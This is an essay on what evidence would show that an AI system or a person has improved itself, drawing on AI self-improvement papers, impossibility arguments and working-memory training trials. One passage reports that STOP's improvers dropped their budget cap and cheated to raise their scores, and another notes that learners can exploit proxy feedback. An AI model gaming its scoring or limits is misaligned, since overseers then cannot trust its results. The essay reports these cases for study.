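# Can a cognitive system improve itself, and what evidence would show it?

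## Stating exactly what is claimed

A thinking system improves itself when it uses its thinking to make itself more effective. The system can be a person who works out a better way to study, a program that rewrites its own code, or a company whose AI models write much of the software behind the next models. The best-known version of the idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would also design better machines. Experiments came much later, nearly all within a short period. In October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a preprint server for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants and found 173 papers, 153 of them from that year (*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, 2026).

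A *self-modification* is a lasting change that a system makes to its own code, weights (the numbers inside a trained AI model), memory, methods or habits. *Effectiveness* is how well a system reaches a stated goal, on a stated range of tasks, with a stated budget of time, money or computation. A self-modification can lower effectiveness or leave it unchanged, so a claim of self-improvement needs evidence of both the change and a gain in effectiveness.

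### One round of the loop

Every process of this kind has a target to change, an *improver* that proposes changes to it, and a *judge* that decides whether each change stays. The judge can be a proof, a test, a person or the system's own opinion. The process also needs a measure of effectiveness and a budget. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) write one round as X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k), Φ(k)]. The improver I takes version k of the target X, together with the feedback Φ, and returns version k+1. The k on I allows the improver itself to differ from one round to the next. Liu and colleagues count judging as part of the improver's work, but an assessor does better to keep the two separate, because an improver that can alter its judge can get a better verdict without improving the system.

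The small program in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) has all of these parts. It started as a few lines of code that prompt a language model, GPT-4, for several improved versions of a program, score each version and return the best. Its ordinary task was to improve programs for a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a hidden subset of the positions in a ten-bit string, labels many strings by whether the bits in those positions add up to an odd or an even number, and gets some labels wrong on purpose. A program for this puzzle has to label new strings.

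Zelikman and colleagues then handed the improver its own source code as the thing to improve. A round went like this:

1. The *incumbent*, the version in use, asked GPT-4 for rewritten versions of itself.
2. Each rewritten version, or *candidate*, went to work on the parity puzzle and produced a puzzle-solving program.
3. The accuracy of that program over 20 puzzles, averaged over five repetitions because GPT-4's output varies, became the candidate's score.
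4. The candidate with the highest score replaced the incumbent and ran the next round.

The judge here is a test that people wrote, and the budget is a cap on running time and model calls. An early design put the cap in the improver's own text, but later versions of the improver dropped it and tried to raise their scores by cheating. Zelikman and colleagues therefore moved the cap into the description of the scoring function.

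With GPT-4, average accuracy rose over one to three rounds of rewriting on a *held-out test* of 50 puzzles, meaning tasks that neither the improver nor the selection of changes had used. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same procedure made the improver worse. The rewriting changed the *harness*, also called a scaffold, which is the code around an AI model that handles its tools, memory and search. Because GPT-4 itself did not change, Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not recursive self-improvement in the full sense.

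They also tested one of the better improvers on five new problems to look for *transfer*, a gain that carries over to tasks unlike those on which the system obtained it. On 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original improver. On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which is about placing facilities at low cost, it scored 22.1%, compared with 20.6%. The gain carried over to both problems, but it was so small on the second that "it transfers" would be a poor summary of the two results.

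An *ablation* repeats an experiment with one component removed to see what that component contributed. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the published figures for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. When the part that writes the modifications was held fixed, the score reached only 39%. Without the archive of older versions from which new ones could branch, it reached 23%. By these figures, the archive contributed more to the gain than the self-editing did.

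### Four claims

The claim that a program "improved itself" can mean four things. The program may have found a better answer after more tries. It may have made a *task gain*, a lasting rise in effectiveness at ordinary tasks, or an *improver gain*, a lasting rise in the ability to find further improvements. Or its improver gains may have led to further improver gains, which is *recursive self-improvement*. Each claim requires different evidence, and for the last three the table follows Chen, Zhu and Zheng.

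| Claim | What the data would show | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A better answer after more tries | On one task, revision beats the same number of unconnected attempts | A best-so-far score that rises |
| Task gain | The final version beats the original on a held-out test with an equal budget | A higher score on the tasks that guided the changes |
| Improver gain | A later and an earlier improver start from the same system with the same budget, and the later one produces the better successor | A better final system; an improver that is able to edit itself |
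| Gains that keep building | The improver comparison, repeated over generations, keeps showing new gains, with the total cost counted | Scores that speed up during development; a few good rounds |

A student who redrafts an essay five times has a better essay, but this is a task gain only if the first draft of the student's next essay is also better.

The line between a task gain and an improver gain is harder to see. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. An engineer can teach the robot a recovery motion, correct its model of what happens on contact, or save a fix that once worked. All of these improve what the robot does. If the robot keeps choosing the wrong kind of repair, the engineer needs to change how it collects attempts, judges them and learns from them, and only this change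 affects how the robot improves.

One example of an improver gain is the result for a system called MetaRSI, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng single out. Its developers made two copies of one released system. The original improver raised the first copy's score by 4.9 points, and an updated improver with the same budget raised the second's by 7.2. Both figures are task gains, and the improver gain is the difference between them, 2.3 points. A single run could not have shown this, because a system's gains may shrink as it nears the top of the scale even while its improver gets better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 39% ablation shows that letting the improver change helped over a whole run, but it doesn't measure an improver gain, because the two runs passed through different versions of the agent. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 4 that compared an earlier and a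 later improver from identical starting points on the same budget.

STOP is one of the few earlier works with such a comparison, but it is unusual because its ordinary task is improving programs, so a task gain is nearly the same as an improver gain. Even so, Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver that has become better at improving puzzle programs has not necessarily become better at rewriting itself.

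Definitions of "gains that keep building" differ in how much they require. Luo and colleagues require that what the system keeps from earlier improvements makes its next revision better, and that the improver uses what it gained to help produce its own next improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng require improver gains that grow. Successive improver gains of 4 points, then 2, then 1 could meet the first standard but would fail the second because they shrink. A forecaster who expects runaway progress needs the second, stricter standard.

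### One word for several things

Published work often fails to distinguish these claims. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions. It proposes classifying the work on two axes instead. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in deployment (393 papers), its weights through training (340), its judge, which the survey calls the evaluator (318), or AI research itself (139). The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The second axis is how closed the loop is. At one end a person reviews every change, and at the other the system generates, checks and applies changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall in between, where an automatic signal checks the changes and people audit the results.

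The axes classify papers by what changed and who checked it, but not by which of the four claims each paper's evidence supports. The deployment category includes both answers that do not persist after the task and harness changes that accumulate. The survey's definition of self-improvement covers a better version of the system "or of its own outputs", so it does not separate a better answer from a task gain. The counts are also rough, because keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts did much of the sorting, and a single annotator made the corrections.

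*AREX-2* (AREX Team, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) explicitly defines self-improvement broadly, as the ability to refine a solution at test time, that is, while the agent works on a task. If r(t) is the expected gain of round t, the total improvement is the sum of the r(t), or roughly the average gain of a productive round multiplied by the number of rounds that stay productive. The 27-billion-parameter agent, given how-to documents, won medals in 81.8% of the machine-learning competitions in the MLE-bench Lite benchmark, compared with 72.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

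But more rounds on one task do not make the agent better at the next. AREX-2's developers made the lasting change earlier, when they trained it on records of another agent's long working sessions. The measure is also the best score so far, which cannot fall, so even random guessing would produce a curve that never goes down.

The AREX Team do claim a lasting effect, which is transfer. After they trained AREX-2 to keep revising its work in machine learning and programming, with no new research data, it beat both earlier AREX models on four benchmarks of research and general reasoning. Those earlier models, described in *AREX* (2026), build on versions of Qwen3.5, while AREX-2 builds on Qwen3.8, so the comparison changes the base model as well as the training data. An ablation that trained the same Qwen3.8 model on the old data alone would separate the two effects.

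*AREX* also uses the stronger phrase, "recursive self-improvement", for a loop that checks its confidence in an answer and then accepts it, refines it or starts again. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces an older, much stricter meaning to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for whom the improvement has to expand the system's capacity to improve. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) favour the older meaning in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, writing that "repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement". The looser usage does little harm as long as nobody treats a result under one meaning as a result under the other.

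### Where the self ends

If the self is the AI model alone, only changes to its weights count as self-improvement, and an assessor holds the harness fixed and compares the old weights with the new ones. By that standard, neither STOP nor the Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself, since the model's weights did not change in either.

Liu and colleagues define the system as the model and its harness together, excluding the tasks and surroundings. Under this definition, frozen weights do little to show that the system cannot improve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns against treating them as a sign of a fixed ceiling, because a rewritten harness may let the system reach new solutions. The assessor has to compare whole agents on equal budgets, record each change to the harness, and check that nobody swapped in a newer model halfway, since any gain from the new model would have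 come from outside the system.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a still larger system, an entire AI research operation that may include human researchers. A test score is not enough to show self-improvement at that scale. A company's models may get better because AI did better research, or because the company hired more people and bought more chips, and the evidence has to distinguish these causes.

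Whether the same events count as self-improvement can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a human team directed the AI agents from the top layer. According to that paper, full recursive self-improvement would require the top layer to be part of the system and to improve too. If the boundary includes the team, the system may have improved itself, but part of that system was human. Otherwise, the agents had outside help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably insists that anyone making such a claim specify how much human involvement there is, and where.

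In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) turns this into an objection by asking what exactly the "self" is supposed to be. He argues that much recent progress comes from rewarding models for answers that a computer can check. Code is checkable, so better coding does not show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would require. He adds that every loop relies on some automatic signal in place of human judgment, that something must generate this signal and something must change it, and that a model cannot at present supply equally good signals for every layer of itself. He suggests that a fully closed loop would end in feedback, like a microphone held next to its own loudspeaker. He cites a study from summer 2026 in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results.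 The agents managed the engineering but failed to abandon approaches that were not working.

This seems right as a demand that claimants say where the system's boundary lies, but it is weaker as a limit on what can happen. The loudspeaker comparison fits a system that receives only its own output, whereas STOP's candidates were tested on puzzles with right answers, and a laboratory gets results from its experiments. The study of research agents is evidence against the company-sized claim, which requires the self to choose its own research directions, but not against claims about a harness. Salvaggio's question about the signal does apply to those smaller claims and can narrow them considerably. In STOP, people wrote the scoring function and OpenAI supplied GPT-4, so the self that improved was a short Python program.

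## Ruling out that the claim is impossible

Some critics hold that no system can improve itself, or that none can beyond a low limit, and several cite a theorem. If self-improvement were impossible, an assessor could dismiss every reported gain as a mistake without looking at the experiment. The opposing case begins with a short argument Good made in 1965.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

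1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition and the second is hard to dispute. The third is less secure because Good compares the machine with any one person, but a large team would presumably have built it, and a machine can outperform each engineer on a team without outperforming the team as a whole. The third step also assumes that a better design exists. The fourth step, the explosion, follows only if the third step repeats and diminishing returns do not shrink the gains too fast, though Good called it unquestionable.

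These doubts still allow a weaker conclusion. Machine design is a task, so a machine that can get better at tasks in general can presumably get better at designing machines. As with STOP, a task gain in machine design is nearly the same as an improver gain.

### Yudkowsky's case and some existing examples

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) splits any self-improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In a *weakly* self-improving process, the improver stays the same while the content builds on itself. His example is human culture, where new knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire although the brain has hardly changed. In a *strongly* self-improving process, better content also makes a better improver. He calls an AI designed for this a "seed AI".

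Yudkowsky's main argument is that if people can build an AI and improve it until it roughly matches a human, it would be odd if the AI could never learn to do the programming work its makers had already done. It could start before it matched them, because a program can make up for limited understanding with speed and immunity to boredom. He sees no evidence of a ceiling at the human level, and thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to ask whether there is a limit sat exactly at it. That is a good reason to doubt a ceiling at exactly our level, but it doesn't exclude one somewhat higher. He also admits that nobody knows where open-ended self-improvement would begin.

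Some processes already act on themselves. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and an optimising compiler makes the resulting program run faster. If a slow, unoptimised copy of such a compiler translates its own source code, it produces a faster copy of itself. The gain ends after one round, because the faster copy makes the same decisions and so produces the same program again. Yudkowsky does not count a compiler's optimisations as self-improvement, because they don't change the program's design. But if effectiveness includes a time budget, the faster compiler has made a task gain.

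A child who learns to read can then learn from books, which is a simple case of learning to learn. This is weak self-improvement if the improver is the brain alone, and strong if the improver includes the methods the brain has acquired.

Evolution is the most disputed example. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that each structure evolution builds enlarges the space it has to search, so it should have stalled at single-celled life. Because it did not, he infers that some technique keeps reducing the search as complexity grows. Yudkowsky disagrees, at least about the human line. He thinks the process never became smarter, and earlier adaptations only opened up new possibilities for later ones. Sexual reproduction seems to support Hall's view, because it evolved and then changed how later variation arises. Evolution does not think, so the example shows only that a process can improve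 how it improves.

### Designing something cleverer than the designer

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that no AI will develop an AI greater than itself, "no more than any of us can". Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.)

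Chess programs show that a product can exceed its designer's ability, which refutes the simplest version of the premise. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which none of its programmers could have done. A designer needs a way to produce candidates and a way to recognise a better one, and neither requires the designer to be as good as the result.

Chollet's own, more careful version is that civilisation as a whole, with its books, computers and countless people, will build superhuman AI, so we shouldn't expect a single AI to do the same alone. MIRI replies that this argument would need the general premise that no single agent gets much further on any problem than civilisation has got with a lot of effort. AlphaGo Zero is the counterexample, because it started without human games and, after playing against itself for three days, surpassed everything people had learned about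 Go.

So the premise is false as a general law. AI design might still be an exception, and AlphaGo Zero can't settle that because it was better at playing Go, not at designing Go programs. Yudkowsky asks what would make AI design special, which is a fair question for anyone who claims that self-improvement is impossible. To show that AI design is like Go, a forecaster would need evidence from outside the exchange.

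### Understanding oneself completely

Another objection is that a system must understand itself before it can improve itself, and that this leads to a regress. A complete model of the system would have to include a model of that model, and so on. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) lists this among the obstacles, along with the point that an agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first.

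The point about prediction is partly right, since a system can't in general run a full simulation of itself inside itself to learn what it will do before it does it. But a program can contain a complete description of itself, in the form of its source code, without an infinite regress. Kleene's recursion theorem, from the 1930s, guarantees that programs can use their own descriptions. STOP's improver received its source code as input.

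The system does not need complete understanding either. A program with a slow sorting routine can try a replacement, check that both routines return the same lists on many inputs, and keep the faster one, all without a model of the rest of the program. Yudkowsky expects a young AI to begin this way, on small parts of itself with clear measures supplied by its programmers. A change to one part may damage another part that the tests do not cover, which is a reason for better tests. Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, is an obstacle only for systems that require proof.

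### Getting information from nowhere

The data processing inequality is a theorem about *mutual information*, I(X;Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing Y can lose information about X but cannot add any.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this to a language model that trains on its own output. Let X be the capability the model is meant to acquire and P(t) its parameters in round t. The model uses P(t) to generate questions and answers, then trains on them to produce P(t+1). If neither step uses any other signal about X, the parameters cannot gain information about X, whatever the training method: I(P(t+1);X) ≤ I(P(t);X). Wang and colleagues add that outside data, or a check against true answers, breaks this assumption and can bring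 in new information.

This does forbid something. A sealed system cannot find out today's temperature in Oslo if nothing inside it carries a trace of the answer. But information that a system already has may be of no use to it until it does some work. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a small example, a list of n positions with a single 1 somewhere in it. The list fixes the location completely. A learner that has inspected only b positions has, on average,

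log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits of information about where the 1 is. With eight positions, that is 0 bits at the start, 2 bits after four inspections and the full 3 bits after seven. The list never changed, so the inequality held throughout, and the learner still became better at saying where the 1 was.

Effectiveness can therefore rise while the total information stays the same. Wang and colleagues ran a self-training method called R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose until round 4 and later declined. The inequality alone doesn't explain the rise or the decline, because it limits information, not accuracy. According to the appendix, the checker in this run compared answers with the true ones, so the loop was not closed if training used those comparisons.

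Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same puzzle in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, using the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games from the rules alone. By the usual measures, it gained almost no information, because the rules and the training procedure are both short. They trace the paradox to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. The rules and the finished player are equivalent for such an observer, but very different for one with limited time.

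To test what computation can add, Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated them 48 times by a fixed rule in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The pattern under rule 15 was very regular and held little to learn, so the models mastered it quickly. Rule 30 produced rows that looked random, and the models found no structure in them. Under rule 54 the models improved slowly and learned a good deal of structure. The three rules are almost equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so whether computation produces something worth learning depends on what the system computes.

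### No test that works for every program

Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure that always finishes can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Being better than the incumbent is such a property, so it seems that no judge could do its job.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* overstates the limit when it says it is impossible to test whether an arbitrarily chosen program has a property such as being very intelligent. The theorem rules out a single test that is right about all programs, but many programs can still be tested. For example, anyone can tell that a program whose only instruction is to print 1 will print 1. The paper does acknowledge that programs designed for a specific goal can avoid the problem.

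A judge is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate that is not an improvement, and *complete* if it never rejects one that is. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic judge that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for all programs.

The proof uses a toy score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it stops and prints 1, and otherwise it scores 0. The incumbent prints 0 and so scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the judge and runs it on its own code. If the judge accepts the candidate, the candidate prints 0, so the judge has accepted a program no better than the incumbent. If the judge rejects the candidate, the candidate prints 1, so the judge has rejected a real improvement.

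Moser and colleagues show that a judge that makes random choices still fails on some candidate, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the judge's code makes such a candidate harder to construct, but one still exists.

A system can still improve with a judge that is sound but incomplete, because such a judge misses some improvements but keeps others. If each test has a fixed time limit and the list of candidates is finite, the judge can try every candidate and will find an improvement, as measured within that limit, whenever the list contains one. The trick candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole judging procedure inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not imply that self-improvement is impossible.

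*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) describes a similar limit on a more ambitious claim. An agent with limited resources cannot in general certify for itself that it, or its successor, has general intelligence across tasks it has not seen. It can still get better at the tasks it has seen. The result casts doubt on a developer's announcement of a self-certified general intelligence, but not on a report of a higher score on a held-out test.

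### No method that is best at everything

Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counted equally, no method beats chance.

Suppose someone sees the first two of three coin flips and predicts the third. There are eight possible sequences, and each opening pair is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another. Any prediction rule is therefore right in exactly four of the eight cases, so changing the rule cannot improve its accuracy across the full set of sequences.

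Real problems do not come from the full set. MIRI's reply uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. The rule has no advantage over a constant guess of one half when the coin is fair, but when the coin is biased, the rule's estimates soon approach the true bias and predict better. Someone who also spots repeating patterns does better still in a world that contains them. A claim of self-improvement applies to a range of tasks, and the theorem allows a gain on any range narrower than the full set.

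Changes to a system often bring gains in some areas and losses in others. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity* describes every change as this kind of trade-off, but removing a pointless delay from a program makes it faster on every input and worse on none. Real trade-offs concern transfer. A system that adapts to one kind of problem may get worse at another, so an assessor has to test both.

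Chollet also argues that a mind depends on its body, upbringing and culture. A human brain is adapted to a body with hands and forward-facing eyes, and he doubts that it would survive for long in the body of an octopus. If he is right, improving the brain alone should achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does little for a factory whose other machines are slow.

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky grants that a general learner needs *some* experience before it can handle a specific problem, but his main answer is that the amount need not be large. AlphaGo Zero, for example, got its experience in three days. He also asks why the same argument would not prove that humans could never greatly outdo chimpanzees, who also live in an environment.

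The real disagreement is over how much of the work has to wait for results from the outside world, which the octopus and chimpanzee examples don't address. Suppose a round of research takes 100 days, 90 of them for experiments. Instant thinking would make it only a ninth faster. If experiments took 10 of the 100 days, instant thinking would make it ten times faster. Go is about as favourable a domain for Yudkowsky's case as there can be, since a computer can play millions of games without waiting for outside results. Yudkowsky himself guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress by a factor of 50, so he expects bottlenecks to prevent most of the gain.

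Chollet accepts that self-improvement happens. He writes that civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving, at what he considers a roughly linear pace. The disagreement is about which system improves and how fast.

### The bootstrap fallacy

In AI and cognitive science, the "bootstrap fallacy" is the supposed mistake of believing that a machine could improve itself without limit. No theorem supports calling this belief a fallacy. Hall explains that the idea comes from decades of learning programs that started well and then stalled. The most cited examples are two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat: AM, which explored mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules of thumb.

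Hall accepts this verdict on many particular programs and asks if it extends to all possible ones. He collects further arguments that it does. One is that chimpanzees learn but will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they try. Another is that people learn fastest in childhood and then slow down. A third is that any learner needs a built-in bias towards some patterns, so a fast learner can learn only a narrow range of things.

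The record is weak evidence that self-improvement is impossible, because it generalises from failures to achieve *unbounded* improvement. A program that gets better for ten rounds and then stops has still improved itself. The record has also changed since 2007, when Hall could describe automatic programming as a field that had largely disappeared and expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers before they were programmers. That forecast now looks wrong, and programs such as STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine now rewrite working code. Stalling remains common, however. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports that when models revise their own text, the gains routinely level off within a few rounds. The dictum is a good default expectation for a new system that nobody has run for long.

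Hall himself takes the opposite view, mainly because of how science works. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions and eventually die, but the community tries many biases and finds ones that fit some part of reality. He sees no upper bound on what the community can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, he argues, they can build one that emulates the whole community. This would also repair the third step of Good's argument, because the comparison would then be between two groups. He also concludes that a self-improving AI would need a community of research-level AIs, so any takeoff would be slower than some people imagine.

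Not seeing an upper bound does not show that there is none. In addition, the scientific community improves by running experiments, which bring in observations from outside, so its success is no evidence that an isolated mind could improve itself.

### Conditions in place of a ban

Outside correction is the condition that comes up most often, and the mathematics of self-imitation shows why. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that trains only to reproduce its own output. Perfect training would produce an exact copy, which is no improvement, and imperfect training does worse. In a simple version where each generation learns from N random samples of the previous generation's output, diversity shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per round, which is 1% with 100 samples.

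The outside correction can shrink towards zero and still remove the model's initial error, provided that it does not shrink too fast. Zenil and colleagues model each round as a mixture of the current model and an outside source. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the initial error eventually vanishes. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it remains.

A program can provide outside correction without people or new data. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that even a closed system can keep improving if it has good feedback, broad enough experience and enough computing power. He imagines a closed system containing an agent, a list of unproved mathematical statements and Lean, a program that checks proofs. The agent earns a point for each new proof that Lean accepts, and it can save its intermediate results. Over time it proves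 more of the statements and might prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when Schaul wrote.

Schaul calls this system closed, whereas Zenil and colleagues would say that the proof checker keeps it open. They draw the boundary in different places but agree that whether a proof counts does not depend on the agent's opinion of it. Schaul concedes that mathematics makes this easy. In most other areas, the feedback inside a closed system is a proxy for what people care about, and a learner can come to exploit it.

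Limiting the domain and the computing time makes it possible to judge whether an update is an improvement, but a gain may then hold only within those limits. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which a program solves ten tasks, all too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update lets the program solve one task fast enough to count but breaks another that was still too slow to count. After five updates the score is 5, and by that measure the judge was right to accept every update. Without the time limit, though, the program has gone from solving ten tasks to solving five.

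## Learning from people who train their own minds

People have tried to improve their own minds for far longer than programs have, and psychologists have tested many of the methods in controlled trials. Some gains disappeared when researchers added a better comparison group or repeated the experiment, so the trials help show what can mislead an assessor.

The most disputed method trains *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and work on at once. People with more of it tend to do better on tests of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. Proponents hope that expanding working memory will raise fluid intelligence.

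### The claim of 2008

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008) reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* that training working memory improves fluid intelligence. Young adults practised dual n-back, in which a square jumps around a screen while a voice reads out letters. The participant presses a key whenever the square's position or the letter matches the one from n steps earlier, and n rises or falls with the participant's accuracy. After 8 to 19 sessions of about 25 minutes, the trained participants had gained more on intelligence tests than people who had only taken the tests. Those who trained more gained more. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, whether people had trained accounted for 7% of the variation in their later intelligence scores.

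Redick, Shipstead and colleagues re-examined these results in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*. The 2008 paper had combined four small experiments, some with only seven or eight people in a group, and two of the four showed no significant transfer. The link between more training and larger gains was also doubtful. The people with 8 sessions took a different intelligence test from the rest, and those with 19 sessions had 20 minutes to complete the test, compared with 10 minutes for those with 12 or 17.

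Jaeggi's group ran a larger follow-up in 2010, with 25 people who trained on dual n-back and 43 who did not train. On one intelligence test, the n-back group gained 0.98 standard deviations and the untrained group gained 0.10. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and on the usual IQ scale it is 15 points. On the other test, the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, and the difference was not statistically significant.

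### Why scores rise when ability has not

The untrained group's 0.29 is a *practice effect*, meaning that people do better on a test the second time because they have seen that kind of test before. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013) found that n-back trainees improved from 14.5 to 16.1 on a vocabulary test, while people who did no training improved from 13.7 to 15.4. Without the untrained group, the trainees' gain could have been mistaken for evidence that n-back improves vocabulary.

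*Regression to the mean* appears when researchers pick people for their extreme scores. A very low score is usually partly bad luck, which tends not to repeat. An *expectation effect* appears when people try harder, or rate themselves more highly, because they believe a treatment works.

These effects can add up to a large gain. Suppose a brain-training company recruits people who average 85 on a reasoning test with a population mean of 100. After the course they average 99, and the company advertises a 14-point gain. The company is invented, but the corrections below use figures that Redick and colleagues report.

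1. One short reasoning test has a correlation of 0.75 between first and second sittings. People chosen for scoring 15 points below average should then score only 0.75 × 15, or about 11, points below average next time, even if nothing about them has changed. That accounts for 4 of the 14 points.
2. The untrained group's practice effect of 0.29 standard deviations is worth another 4 points.
3. In an early meta-analysis, Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme found that trained groups beat untreated control groups by 0.38 standard deviations, or about 6 points, but had no advantage over control groups that did some other activity.

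| Comparison | Gain left |
|---|---|
| The same people before and after | 14 points |
| Allowing for the choice of low scorers | 10 points |
| Against untrained people who also took the test twice | 6 points |
| Against people who did another activity | 0 points |

In a real trial, an untrained group chosen in the same way would remove the first two errors together.

### Trials with an active control

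An *active control* group does something as demanding as the training being tested but without its supposed active ingredient. Redick and colleagues gave 24 young adults 20 sessions of dual n-back. An active control group of 29 spent 20 sessions looking for a letter F in an increasingly crowded display, a skill that earlier research had found unrelated to working memory. A third group of 20 did no training. Both training groups got better at what they practised, but the three groups' improvements did not differ significantly on any of 17 other tests.

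Thompson's team paired people by age, sex and score on Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence, and randomly assigned one of each pair to train on n-back and the other on tracking moving objects. Both groups roughly doubled their performance on their own task, and the gains lasted at least six months among the people the team retested. Average scores on the matrices, out of 17, fell slightly from 13.3 to 13.2 after n-back and from 13.6 to 13.3 after tracking. They also fell slightly, from 13.3 to 12.7, in a third group that had no training.

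In both trials, n-back did no better than either the active control or no training. The original gain did not replicate, so the active controls could not show whether expectation had caused it. The contrast between 0.38 and zero in the early meta-analysis is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two figures come from different studies, and researchers who use an active control may be more careful in other ways. *How the Design of Technology-Mediated Cognitive Training Paradigms Impacts Efficacy* (2026), a review of training for survivors of childhood cancer, describes a continuing dispute over what counts as an active control. It cites a meta-analysis in which more believable placebos did not consistently produce larger benefits. The last step of the worked example is therefore the least secure. An active control is still worth using, because without one nobody can tell whether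 expectation produced a gain.

The trainees' own opinions would have led to a different conclusion. Of the 23 n-back trainees who answered Redick's survey, 10 thought the study had changed how they did their daily activities, compared with 5 of the 49 other participants. One wrote that it helped with memorising orders at work. Programmers who use AI tools can similarly misjudge their own speed.

Trials of this size can miss a small benefit. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues calculate in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that with 20 people per group, a typical number in the field, an effect must be about 0.9 standard deviations for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a more believable effect of 0.3 with the same probability takes about 175 people per group. Small samples also make the positive results suspect, because only a large difference counts as significant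 in a small trial. The significant results therefore tend to be overestimates, and journals prefer to publish significant results.

In 2010, Adrian Owen and colleagues ran a much larger trial online, with more than 11,000 people taking part for six weeks. Two groups practised different sets of mental exercises, and a third looked up answers to obscure questions. People improved at the exercises they practised, but the training gave them no advantage on other tests, even closely related ones. The trial required as little as ten minutes of training three times a week, which leaves open whether heavier training would improve performance on other tests.

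### What the pooled trials show

Training on one task can improve performance on similar tasks (*near transfer*) or on tasks that have little in common with it (*far transfer*). *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Working-memory training improved scores on other working-memory tests, but it had no convincing effect on reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic when compared with treated control groups.

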